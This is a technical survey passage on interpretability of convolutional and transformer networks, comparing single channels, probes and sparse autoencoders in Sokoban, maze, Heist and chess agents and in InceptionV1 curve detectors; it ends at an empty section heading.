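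Better tuning could therefore have narrowed the 5.9% gap, which is only a rough estimate because it averages four latents in one agent. For the four moves, however, the probes limit what tuning could achieve. It remains unclear whether a dictionary could have separated features that no single channel isolates, and answering that requires knowing what all the channels represent.

### What the channels represent

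In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 hidden-state channels of the same agent, 32 in each layer, and sorted them into groups.

| Group | What activity on a square indicates | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | A box on this square will move in the channel's direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Movement in any of two or more directions | 29 |
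| Next action, local | The agent's next move, marked on the agent's own square | 4 |
| Next action, pooled | The agent's next move, marked on all squares | 4 |
| Objects | The position of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No recognisable pattern | 21 |

The four channels for the pooled next action match the next-move labels in the earlier comparison because those labels also cover the whole board. The first three groups, which the researchers call path channels, together hold the agent's plan. If a box has to go two squares down and then two to the right, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its route and a "right" channel on the next two, so you can read the route off the maps.

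The path channels also encode when a move will happen. Short-term channels predict moves accurately up to about ten steps ahead, while long-term channels do so until the end of the level. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve, which is the probability that a channel is more active on a square where the move will happen than on one where it won't. The long-term channels are needed when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The network then stores the second box's move in a long-term channel and activates the short-term channel for that direction only after the first box has passed.

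To test whether the network relies on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' memory by setting their stored values to zero at each step and letting the network recompute them from the current image and the other channels. A channel could still represent whatever the network can compute within one step, but it could not carry a plan from one step to the next. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3%.

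They then changed channels directly to make the agent take a different move from the one it had chosen. This worked in 99.7% of cases with the pooled next-action channels and in 98.9% with the local ones, but these channels are a weak test because they are only a step or two from the output. The box-movement channels are a better test, and the edit worked in 86.3% of cases with them. It worked in only 53.2% of cases with the agent-movement channels, partly because they only matter when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was.

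### Channels and probes as handles

These scores can be compared with those of probes applied to the same agent. Thomas Bush and colleagues developed this probing method in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A logistic regression uses the activation vector at each square to predict which way the agent or a box will next leave that square, if at all. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, these probes revealed a plan that affects the agent's actions. The way the plan grew from step to step suggested a search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

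Taufeeque and colleagues used this design for the probe edits described earlier. For boxes, the channels' 86.3% is slightly better than the probe's 82.5%, but the difference may not be meaningful given the margins of error. For the agent's own movement, the channels' 53.2% is more than twice the probe's 20.7%.

In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the probe's training objective. The probe gives weight to every channel that helps predict the move, including those that only correlate with the path channels. Part of an edit along the probe's direction therefore changes channels that do not influence the move. Guo and colleagues made the same general point about language models, where activation data alone could not determine the effect of an intervention.

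An autoencoder might have the same weakness, because it can merge channels that are often active together into one atom. An edit that adds the atom changes all of these channels, including any that the network does not use. Neither paper reports edits with latents, so it is unknown whether editing a latent would have worked as well as editing its channel.

The weights provide the strongest argument for treating channels as the agent's units. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the 3×3 filters connecting path channels to one another. The filter from a "right" channel to itself typically passes activity to the next square along, so a planned route grows by a few squares each time the network runs. Other filters extend a route backwards from a target, or link two directions so that the route can turn. The weights for turning are smaller than those for going straight, which fits the agent's preference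 for straight routes. Negative values appear in the path channels at walls and other obstacles, and the same filters carry these values back along the route, cancelling it.

If two routes for a box are equally good, channels for different directions suppress each other on the square where the routes split, and only the stronger one stays active. In one such level, setting the weights between the "down" and "right" box channels to zero kept both routes active. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 levels.

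The clean patterns are averages over many filters, and most individual filters are shifted by a square or contain extra squares. Even so, predictions based on the analysis about edits to the weights held. With a dictionary, the same analysis would also require multiplying each filter by the atoms on one side and the encoder on the other to see how latents affect each other. This extra step is worth the effort only if the latents are better units than the channels.

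### Why an autoencoder might add nothing

Two explanations seem plausible, and both are hypotheses. One is that the memory of the network favours single channels. A ConvLSTM layer updates its memory $c$ and its output $h$, the hidden state on which the autoencoders were trained, roughly as follows:

$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

The gates $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ are maps of the same shape as $c$ that the layer computes from its inputs, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate $f$ controls how much of the old memory the layer keeps in each channel at each square.

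Suppose the network has stored two planned moves on one square, a push to the right with strength 3 in channel 1 and a later push down with strength 1 in channel 2. After the box has moved right, the gate $f = (0, 1)$ erases the first plan and keeps the second. Suppose instead that the network had stored the same plans along two mixed directions, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ for "right" and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ for "down". The memory would be about $(2.83, 1.41)$, and erasing the first plan should leave $(0.71, -0.71)$. A gate between 0 and 1 can shrink a channel but not reverse its sign, so it can't produce this result. The network could still correct the memory by adding something through $i \odot j$, but it would have to compute the right amount first, which is much more complicated than gating separate channels.

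This goes further than the general argument that a nonlinearity singles out the channels. An agent that has to keep one plan while dropping another benefits from storing them in separate channels, and the gates would make that separation useful on every move.

The other explanation is that the network has few features to represent relative to its number of channels. Boxes and the agent can each move in four directions, and representing these over both a short and a long range takes 16 features. The next move and the positions of a few objects bring the total to about two dozen, and the network has 96 channels. The counts in the table suggest that it had more channels than it needed, since it used 20 for the direction of boxes alone. When a network can give each feature one or more channels of its own, there is no superposition for a dictionary to undo.

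However, this count includes only the features that the researchers recognised. The 29 combined-path channels respond to two or more directions, and another 21 have no label, so more than half of the 96 channels do not represent one simple thing. If the network keeps additional features in superposition, they are probably in these channels. A dictionary would be most useful here, where one could check whether its latents separate the directions better than any single channel does.

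Other networks could help distinguish between the explanations. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a convolutional network without memory or gates on Sokoban. A probe for the boxes' future directions reached an F1 score of 84.5% using all of that network's layers, but at most 63.9% using any single layer. The network therefore represents the plan without gates, though it spreads it over several layers. If single channels matched the latents there as well, gates could not be the reason. One could also retrain the original agent with 8 or 16 channels per layer instead of 32. If lack of competition is the reason, the latents should start to outperform the channels at some point as the number of channels falls.

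### Eleven channels for one piece of cheese

A maze agent provides some evidence that channels can correspond to features even without gates. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a feedforward network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. During training, the goal, a piece of cheese, was always within a 5×5 area in the top right corner of the maze. In mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, much like the CoinRun agent that runs past a misplaced coin.

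A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels on a 16×16 grid. By looking at the maps, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels whose activity follows the cheese when it is moved around the maze. To test these channels, they replaced their activations in one maze with those recorded in another, and checked whether the agent's preferred move changed at the junction where it chooses between the cheese and the corner. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly convey the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information about the maze.

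A much smaller edit was enough to redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55, one of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they computed a score for the direct path to each square:

$$\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\Big)^{1/n}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the agent takes the correct step at point $t$ of a path with $n$ steps. The score is a typical probability per step, so paths of different lengths can be compared. On mazes of 13×13 squares with the cheese removed, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

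The difference compounds over a path. At a constant probability of 0.647 per step, the agent would complete a given ten-step path without an error 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. Combining the channels gave better control than the single channel, even though all of them seem to represent the same thing. A dictionary atom that covers all eleven would provide the same combination in a single unit. In this respect, a dictionary could improve on single channels more in the maze agent than in the Sokoban agent, where combining channels with a probe hardly improved detection.

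Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways to follow the cheese. The partial edits to the CoinRun agent's buzzsaw factor led to the same conclusion. A dictionary trained on the layer might reveal some of the missing channels or directions. Mini and colleagues found their eleven channels by eye, and a feature spread thinly over many channels is easy to miss that way.

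The maze agent suggests that channels line up with features because there is little competition for channels. It has no gates, its game contains little more than walls, the agent and the cheese, and it uses at least eleven channels for one object. But this evidence is indirect, because nobody has compared these channels with latents.

### Several targets in the same channels

Heist is a related game with more targets. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. Researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers on an unlimited supply of levels and found that its later layers had no separate channels for each target. When they put a different key, or the gem, at the end of the same corridor, the same channels were active and only their average activation strength changed.

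The strength of the activations affected which object the agent went for. In a maze without locks, where it could go straight to any of the four objects, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time.

They then trained per-position autoencoders on the last two convolutional layers, with four latents per channel and an L1 penalty, to see whether latents would separate what the channels had mixed. Five autoencoders per layer gave consistent results. Putting the reconstructions into the network preserved the agent's performance almost completely, but the latents behaved like the channels. When they set one latent to a high value at a single place in the maze, it could attract the agent to different objects depending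 on the value. They concluded that the shared channels are a real property of the network and not a mixture that a dictionary could have separated.

The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Most of the successful edits needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity, so they provide little evidence about what the latents represent in ordinary play. The explained variance was close to 100%, which could mean that the sparsity penalty was weak, and an autoencoder with a weak penalty can copy the channels.

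This kind of autoencoder also could not have found a separate feature for each target if the network represents targets by strength. Suppose blue, green and red correspond to activations of 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction $d$. One atom then reconstructs all three cases with a single active latent, which is the sparsest code possible. The encoder could not give green its own latent, because the input to a latent's ReLU changes steadily along $d$, so a latent that is active at 2 must also be active at 1 or 3. The autoencoder distinguishes features by direction, so it would represent these targets as one feature of varying strength whether or not the network treats them as separate.

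A linear probe that read all of the activations in either of these layers identified the current target with at least 97% accuracy, so some combination of channels and positions distinguishes the targets, and they probably differ in more than strength. Several channels in the first layer each detect the blue key, the red key or the gem with more than 90% accuracy. This network therefore also has specialised channels, but they come before the layers on which the researchers trained their autoencoders.

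## Contrastive sparse autoencoders on Leela Chess Zero

The dictionaries for AlphaZero and the Sokoban agent describe one board at a time. Comparing the boards that two lines of play lead to may help explain why a chess program prefers one line to the other. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) made this comparison for AlphaZero and looked for a direction that separates the two lines. A year later, Poupart built the same comparison into a sparse autoencoder for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

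### One direction for each plan

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of that preprint, defines a dynamic concept as one that motivates a sequence of moves. For example, a plan might make a player's pieces more active or avoid the loss of a piece.

AlphaZero's tree search explores many continuations of a position and settles on one. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations of some layer when the network evaluates the board $t$ moves into the chosen line. Let $z_t^-$ be the activations at the same depth of a line that the search rated lower. Schut and colleagues then solve

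$$\min_v\ \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ \ge\ v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T .$$

The resulting vector $v$ gives every board in the better line at least as high a score as its counterpart in the worse line. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers leave out pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary. As written, $v = 0$ satisfies every constraint with an objective value of zero, so the scores must differ by a positive margin, such as 1.

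Suppose a layer has three activations. The better line's activations minus the worse line's are (1, 0.5, 0) after one move and (1, −0.2, 0.4) after two. The solution is $v = (1, 0, 0)$, because the first activation is higher in the better line both times and putting weight on the other two would raise the L1 norm.

The constraints narrow down $v$ far less in a real layer. The last layer of AlphaZero's main body has 256 channels on 64 squares, so $v$ has 16,384 entries. A line ten moves deep, compared with five worse lines, gives at most 50 constraints. Many vectors satisfy all of them, including some that fit only the quirks of one position. Schut and colleagues therefore use worse lines that branch off at several depths, which adds constraints and should make a polysemantic vector less likely. Each vector is also tied to particular squares, unlike the atoms of a per-position dictionary.

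The next step tested whether another network could learn each concept, and it removed 97.6% of the candidates. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, whose search lines satisfy the same constraints. They took an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero whose top move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained this checkpoint to imitate the final network on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. A further filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, keeping only those that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than activations from human games.

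Students taught with prototypes improved more than students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games, both on unseen prototypes and on random positions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from prototypes being better training material in general, whatever concept they share.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the surviving concepts on four current or former world chess champions. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

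All four players improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it, with individual gains between 6 and 42 percentage points. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which provoked a pawn move to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough to justify a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

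The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The gains add up to 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, of which eight improved, three stayed the same and two got worse. Since each gain is a whole number, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, compared with seven on the published figures. This is still some evidence of learning, but much weaker.

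It is also unclear what the players learned. All four studied concept puzzles, so no players studied an equal number of other AlphaZero moves for comparison. The student networks did have such a comparison, and there the benefit spread to unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves, although they think players at this level are less susceptible to that.

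### Pairs of boards

Leela Chess Zero also combines a convolutional network with a tree search. The network that Poupart studied receives 112 maps of the board, similar to AlphaZero's input. It outputs a probability for each of 1,858 moves (the policy), the chances of a win, draw or loss, and an estimate of how many moves remain. Its residual blocks include squeeze-and-excitation steps. These rescale each channel by a factor computed from averages over the whole board, so information from one corner can affect every square.

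The data came from about 20,000 games in the archives of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a competition between chess programs. Poupart skipped the opening moves and drew 200,000 boards for training and 20,000 for testing. From each root board, one line of play follows the network's preferred moves, and other lines follow moves sampled from the rest. Poupart calls the first line optimal and the others suboptimal.

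Here, "optimal" means preferred by the network itself. Schut and colleagues took their better line from the tree search, which checks the network's initial move preferences against the positions that follow, whereas Poupart took lines directly from the network's outputs. To choose among ways of combining these outputs, Poupart tested them in matches against the policy alone, which beat nearly all of them. Poupart did not use a stronger engine to check whether the preferred moves were good. The paper's network checkpoints also range in rating from 1,893 to 4,238, so "optimal" can refer to very different standards of play.

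For each square, Poupart joins the activation vector on the root board $s_0$ to the vector for that square $t$ moves later:

$$h^+ = [\,h(s_0);\ h(s_t^+)\,], \qquad h^- = [\,h(s_0);\ h(s_t^-)\,].$$

The root half is the same in both vectors. Any difference between $h^+$ and $h^-$ comes from the later boards.

To compute $h(s_t^+)$, the network receives the later board as its input. If the preferred line moves a rook to e8, then $h(s_t^+)$ contains "rook on e8" because the rook is there. The network need not have planned that move when it evaluated the root board. A latent that distinguishes the lines may therefore describe the positions that preferred moves lead to and give little evidence of a plan. This is less of a problem for AlphaZero, because its search evaluates those later boards before choosing a move. Poupart is also interested in the network together with its search, but the lines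 in the training data come from the network alone.

### Common and differentiating latents

The autoencoder encodes each pair into one list of latents, which has two parts. The $c$-latents should hold what both lines have in common, and the $d$-latents should hold what distinguishes them. To the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, Poupart adds

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \lVert c^+ - c^- \rVert_1 + \lVert d^+ \odot d^- \rVert_1 ,$$

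where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A $c$-latent costs something whenever its activation differs between the lines. A $d$-latent costs something only when it is active in both.

Take an autoencoder with two $c$-latents and three $d$-latents. On one square, the two lines give

$$c^+ = (2.0,\ 0.5), \quad c^- = (1.6,\ 0.5), \quad d^+ = (1.5,\ 0,\ 0.6), \quad d^- = (0,\ 0.9,\ 0.5).$$

The $c$-latents differ by 0.4 in the first entry and agree in the second, so they add 0.4 to the loss. The products of the $d$-latents are 0, 0 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which brings the loss to 0.7. The first two $d$-latents behave as intended, since each is active in only one line. The third is active in both, and minimizing the loss reduces each of its activations in proportion to the other. The weaker activation, 0.5, is reduced faster, so the product term tends to leave the latent active in only one line.

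Rescaling can still lower the contrastive loss, although Poupart prevented this for the sparsity penalty. Halving every activation in the example and doubling the length of every atom reduces the first term from 0.4 to 0.2 and the second from 0.3 to 0.075, while the reconstruction stays the same. Training evidently did not lower the loss very far in this way, because the contrastive loss was still 10.7 at the end, compared with 26.7 for the sum of the activations in one vector. The separation into common and differentiating latents was therefore far from complete.

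Two further terms support the split. One asks the $c$-latents to reconstruct the root board's activations by themselves. The other trains a linear classifier to tell from the $d$-latents which line a vector came from. Let $P(d)$ be its estimated probability that the line is the preferred one. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\pm = -\log P(d^+) - \log\big(1 - P(d^-)\big).$$

If the classifier gives 0.7 for the preferred line and 0.4 for the other, the loss is 0.36 + 0.51 = 0.87. A classifier that always gives 0.5 would have a loss of 1.39.

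*Dual-Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Features of Musical Interpretation* makes a comparable split in a music generator, with one group of latents for the identity of a piece and another for how someone performs it. Information about which piece is playing comes from outside the model, whereas the chess version has no outside source for its labels.

### What the dictionary learned

The finished autoencoder has 2,048 latents, eight for each of the 256 numbers it reconstructs. Poupart does not make clear whether 256 is the length of a single activation vector or of the joined pair. On average, 73 latents are active per vector, and the reconstruction explains 81% of the variance. Relative to input size, about as many latents are active as in the published Sokoban autoencoder, but the reconstruction is less accurate.

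The table summarises Poupart's checks on unseen boards. The last three columns describe a linear classifier that uses the latents to predict whether a vector belongs to the preferred line.

| Latents used | Active on < 0.1% of vectors | Active on > 10% of vectors | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ($c$) | 153 | 58 | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| Differentiating ($d$) | 0 | 119 | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
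| Both | 153 | 177 | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

All 153 dead latents are $c$-latents. The paper does not report how many latents each group has, so the share of $c$-latents that are dead is unknown.

The $d$-latents have the opposite problem, with 119 of them active on more than 10% of vectors. If each is active in only one line of each pair, as the loss intends, it must distinguish the lines on more than 20% of squares. It is hard to think of a specific chess idea that would do this, and Poupart calls these latents over-general. The remaining contrastive loss suggests that some of them may also be active in both lines at once.

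Poupart writes that the classifier did better with $c$-latents than with $d$-latents, but the table shows the reverse on all three measures. If the table is right, the split worked in the intended direction, but only slightly. With equal numbers of vectors from both kinds of line, the three F1 scores correspond to accuracies of about 54%, 57% and 58%. A classifier that labelled every vector "preferred" would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 score of 0.67, which is higher than any in the table.

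The small advantage of the $d$-latents is also partly a result of the training objective, which rewarded them for distinguishing the lines and rewarded the $c$-latents for being identical in both. If the $c$-latents had been perfectly identical, the classifier would have performed at chance on them.

These scores could be low even if the latents are good, because the classifier sees one square at a time and the two lines may hardly differ on many squares. It might be impossible to do much better than 58% from a single square. The paper doesn't report results for the same classifier trained on the raw activations, which would show how much there was to find, or on an ordinary autoencoder's latents, which would show what the contrastive loss adds.

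### Protection, rook threats and the corner square

To examine individual latents, Poupart collected the 16 samples that activated each latent most and drew its activity over the whole board. He presents two latents as meaningful and describes them as "cherry-picked".

One latent seems to concern the safety of pieces. On one board it is active on the king, on a traditionally safe square for the king and on the path between them. On another, the black king is in serious danger, and Poupart suggests that the latent relates to bringing the queen back to defend. The other latent seems to mark rook threats, for both White and Black. In one example it is active on a square from which a black rook could give check, and in another on a knight that a white rook should capture.

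Both descriptions are plausible, but two boards for each are too few to rule out simpler ones. The rook latent could mark every square that a rook attacks, which would make it a board feature unrelated to threats. It could also mark the destination of whatever move the network is about to play, which was a rook move in both examples. A short program could distinguish these cases by listing, for thousands of boards, the squares that a rook attacks, the squares from which it could give check and the destination of the preferred move. McGrath and colleagues did not do this kind of count for their AlphaZero factors either, though it was needed there too. The protection latent would be harder to score, because "a safe place for the king" has no exact definition.

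Even a perfect dictionary might contain many latents that nobody can name. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts such as control of the centre in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers. If Leela's network is similar, familiar chess terms would best describe latents from its early layers.

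Poupart also shows latents that the dictionary should not contain. One is active mostly on a1, the lower left corner from White's side, though on some boards it is inactive or behaves differently. When the input shows the board from Black's side, the activity appears on a8. Zero-padding could explain this latent, but so could the rook that each player starts with on that corner. Boards where that rook has moved away would help distinguish the two explanations.

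Square-specific latents may be common in this dictionary. Poupart used entropy to measure how evenly each latent's activity is spread over the board, and the average was 2.25. With natural logarithms, a latent equally active on all 64 squares would have an entropy of 4.16, and 2.25 corresponds to an even spread over nine or ten squares (about five if Poupart used base 2). Some concentration is natural, because kings and pawns tend to occupy certain squares. But the latents evidently do not ignore location, even though all squares share one set of weights.

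Another unwanted latent is specific to a single line of play. It is active on almost every square of one board and inactive on the other board shown. Poupart compares such latents to lookup tables and finds this pattern more often among the $c$-latents. The training data may encourage the pattern by repeating the same vectors many times, since the root board's activations appear in every pair drawn from that root, at every depth and in both kinds of line.

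The reconstruction was equally good on training and validation data, which seems to be evidence against memorisation. But that depends on how Poupart split the boards, because two boards from the same game can be nearly identical. Instead of memorised boards, a latent that covers the whole board could represent a fact about the whole position, such as a rare type of endgame, since squeeze-and-excitation would spread that information to every square. Such a latent should activate again in other games with the same kind of position.

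Poupart grouped the latents by when they are active and arranged the groups in a tree, to deal with many latents at once. Atoms in the same group were no more alike than atoms from different groups, so edits with two latents from the same group could have different effects.

### A board that turns after every move

Leela's network always receives the board from the perspective of the player to move. On Black's turn, the ranks are reversed, so a8 takes the place of a1, and the "own pieces" maps hold Black's pieces. This lets the network use the same weights for both players but complicates comparisons between boards.

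If White is to move on the root board and the continuation is one move deep, the cell that holds e2 on the root board holds e7 on the later board. Joining the two vectors for this cell therefore combines information about opposite sides of the board, with the colours exchanged. The cells match again if the later board comes after Black's reply.

The latents' heatmaps can also change with every turn, which Poupart calls a blinking problem. He proposes pairing only boards with the same player to move, which implies that the published dictionary was trained on mixed pairs. In a mixed pair, the root and continuation have different orientations, which makes it harder to follow a latent from the position where a plan starts to the one where it succeeds. The contrast between the two lines is unaffected, because boards at the same depth have the same orientation.

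Schut and colleagues had a similar problem with concepts that matter only to the player carrying out a plan. For these concepts, they applied their constraint at every second move, when it is that player's turn.

### The reviews and what came of them

Poupart submitted the paper to a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML 2024 and later published a summary of the reviewers' main criticisms. The reviewers wanted more detail on the hyperparameters, the layers used and how the contrastive loss fitted into training, as well as a comparison with ordinary sparse autoencoders and other methods. They thought that a few selected examples did not establish that the latents were monosemantic or matched chess concepts, and that the classifier's scores were barely above the threshold. They also saw no use for the clustering and no evidence that the latents influence the network's moves.

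These criticisms are fair, except that Poupart did train ordinary autoencoders, on ten layers of four checkpoints. More latents tended to be active in later layers, and fewer in stronger checkpoints. But the only direct comparison with the contrastive version was of the angles between atoms, which were similar in both, so it could not show whether the contrastive loss finds better latents.

In response, Poupart planned to add comparisons with simple heuristic models and ordinary autoencoders, run an ablation study removing latents one at a time, and describe the latents found in more detail. Poupart also planned to rethink or drop the clustering, but left a proper benchmark for chess to later research because of the work it would take.

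Poupart carried out part of this plan for the workshop poster, using puzzles from the chess website Lichess. Poupart first measured the network's perplexity, which rises as the network assigns lower probability to the moves it is scored on. For both kinds of autoencoder, Poupart then replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, removed each latent separately, and recorded how much the perplexity and the reconstruction changed. Removing contrastive latents affected performance more, while removing ordinary latents affected the reconstruction more.

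This addresses the reviewers' two most important requests, and the result favours the method. Ideally, the latents in a dictionary of plans would contribute little to the reconstruction and much to the choice of move. However, the poster shows the result only as a plot of two distributions, without numbers, so it is unclear how large or reliable the difference is. The training may also explain the result. The contrastive autoencoder learned from lines that follow the network's preferred moves, with an extra loss for recognising them, so its latents would probably carry information about the next move even if the network never looked further ahead.

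The remaining limitations, according to the poster, are shallow interpretation of the latents, shallow analysis of their relevance and poor generalisation. The poster again lists a benchmark as future work. The preprint's public record shows only one version, which Poupart submitted on 6 June 2024, before these experiments appeared.

Neither the paper nor the poster measures precision and recall for a named latent or compares latents with single channels. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* includes a raw-neuron baseline for language models trained on board games, and the neurons did surprisingly well on Othello. Leela's convolutional network applies its nonlinearities channel by channel, so single channels could be a strong baseline there too.

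### One token for each square

Newer versions of Leela use a transformer instead of a convolutional network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied one with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Attention can move information between any two squares in a single layer.

A per-position autoencoder fits this network without changes, because each layer still has one vector for each square. The case for it may even be stronger here, since a transformer's architecture gives its residual stream no privileged basis. Jenner and colleagues found that the vectors do relate to their squares. Information about a move is mostly stored in the vectors for the squares that the move involves.

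Their experiments also test planning more directly, because the network receives only the starting board. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations on one square with those from the changed board.

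The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of only 0.55. A probe on part of the activations also identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

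This suggests a specific kind of latent to look for in a dictionary. On the starting board, a latent for planned moves should be active at the square where a later move will end, and removing it there should make the network less likely to find the first move. Pairs of boards that differ by a single piece would also suit a contrastive autoencoder better than pairs of continuations, because the two boards would be mostly the same and the differentiating latents would have fewer irrelevant changes to represent. Both boards could also have the same player to move, so the board would not turn between them.

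## Curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1

A program can draw a curve of any size and orientation, so it is far easier to check whether a unit detects curves than whether it detects rook threats. Curves are also the clearest case of a per-position autoencoder finding features that single channels lack. Gorton trained such autoencoders on InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network that classifies photographs, and found latents for curve orientations that none of the network's known curve detectors cover. InceptionV1 is not a policy network, but its convolutional layers produce the same kind of activation grid.

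### Ten neurons with gaps between them

Papers on image networks usually call a channel a neuron. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in mixed3b, the last of the network's five "early vision" layers. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves that bulge in a particular direction, and more weakly as the curve turns away from it. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on the response. Curve orientations span a full 360° because a curve, unlike a straight line, looks different after half a turn.

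The researchers examined neuron 379 most closely. It fires on 11% of the dataset. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. The neuron was highly selective when it fired strongly. But strong activations are rare, and when the researchers extrapolated from the labels to the whole dataset, the neuron seemed to fire weakly or not at all on most curves. They attribute this partly to labelling errors, so they don't report precision or recall. When they weighted images by activation strength instead, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

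Cammarata and colleagues got clearer results with drawings. They generated curves of many orientations and radii, some of which raised neuron 379's response to 24 standard deviations above its average on natural images. Sharp angles had less effect, and the response grew as the researchers rounded them off. Together, the ten neurons cover most orientations. When their responses are plotted around a circle, there are two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes artificial curve neurons built by hand, which roughly reproduced the natural neurons' responses across a range of radii and orientations.

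The gaps are odd, because a network that recognises objects in photographs should need curves at every orientation. The same layer also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, and Cammarata and colleagues note that these help to fill the gaps. We would expect this from superposition. Suppose neuron D responds with strength 1 to curves at 80° and at 200°, and neuron S responds with strength 1 at 200° only. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(D - S)$ is 1 at 80° and 0 at 200°. This combination isolates the 80° curve, which neither neuron does alone, and an autoencoder's encoder can learn combinations of this kind.

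### Dictionaries for five layers

Gorton trained one autoencoder for each of the five early layers.

| Layer | Part of the layer | Latents per channel | Sparsity penalty $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | all | 2 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| conv2d1 | all | 4 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| conv2d2 | all | 4 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 8 | $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 8 | $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |

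These dictionaries are small compared with the Sokoban dictionaries, which had at least 16 latents per channel. The training data came from ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs, so sampling ten positions per image gave only around ten million different vectors.

From mixed3a onwards, each layer of InceptionV1 has parallel branches with different window sizes, and the network joins their outputs. Earlier work had found the curve detectors of mixed3b concentrated in the 5×5 branch, so Gorton trained a dictionary on that branch alone. A later dictionary for the whole layer partly justified this choice, because the latents most concentrated in the 5×5 branch tended to be curve detectors. But even the most concentrated latent had only about 80% of its positive weight in that branch, so the curve latents from the single branch are probably fragments of slightly larger features.

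Gorton first had to fix the PyTorch copy of InceptionV1, because one of its normalisation steps differed slightly from the original. The difference changed the network's behaviour significantly and would have made the results impossible to compare with the earlier work on neurons. To interpret a latent, Gorton divided its range of activation into ten equal intervals and drew random images from each, to avoid judging the latent by its strongest examples. Gorton also used feature visualisation, which had produced only clouds of colour for the CoinRun agent.

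### What Gorton measured and what Gorton judged by eye

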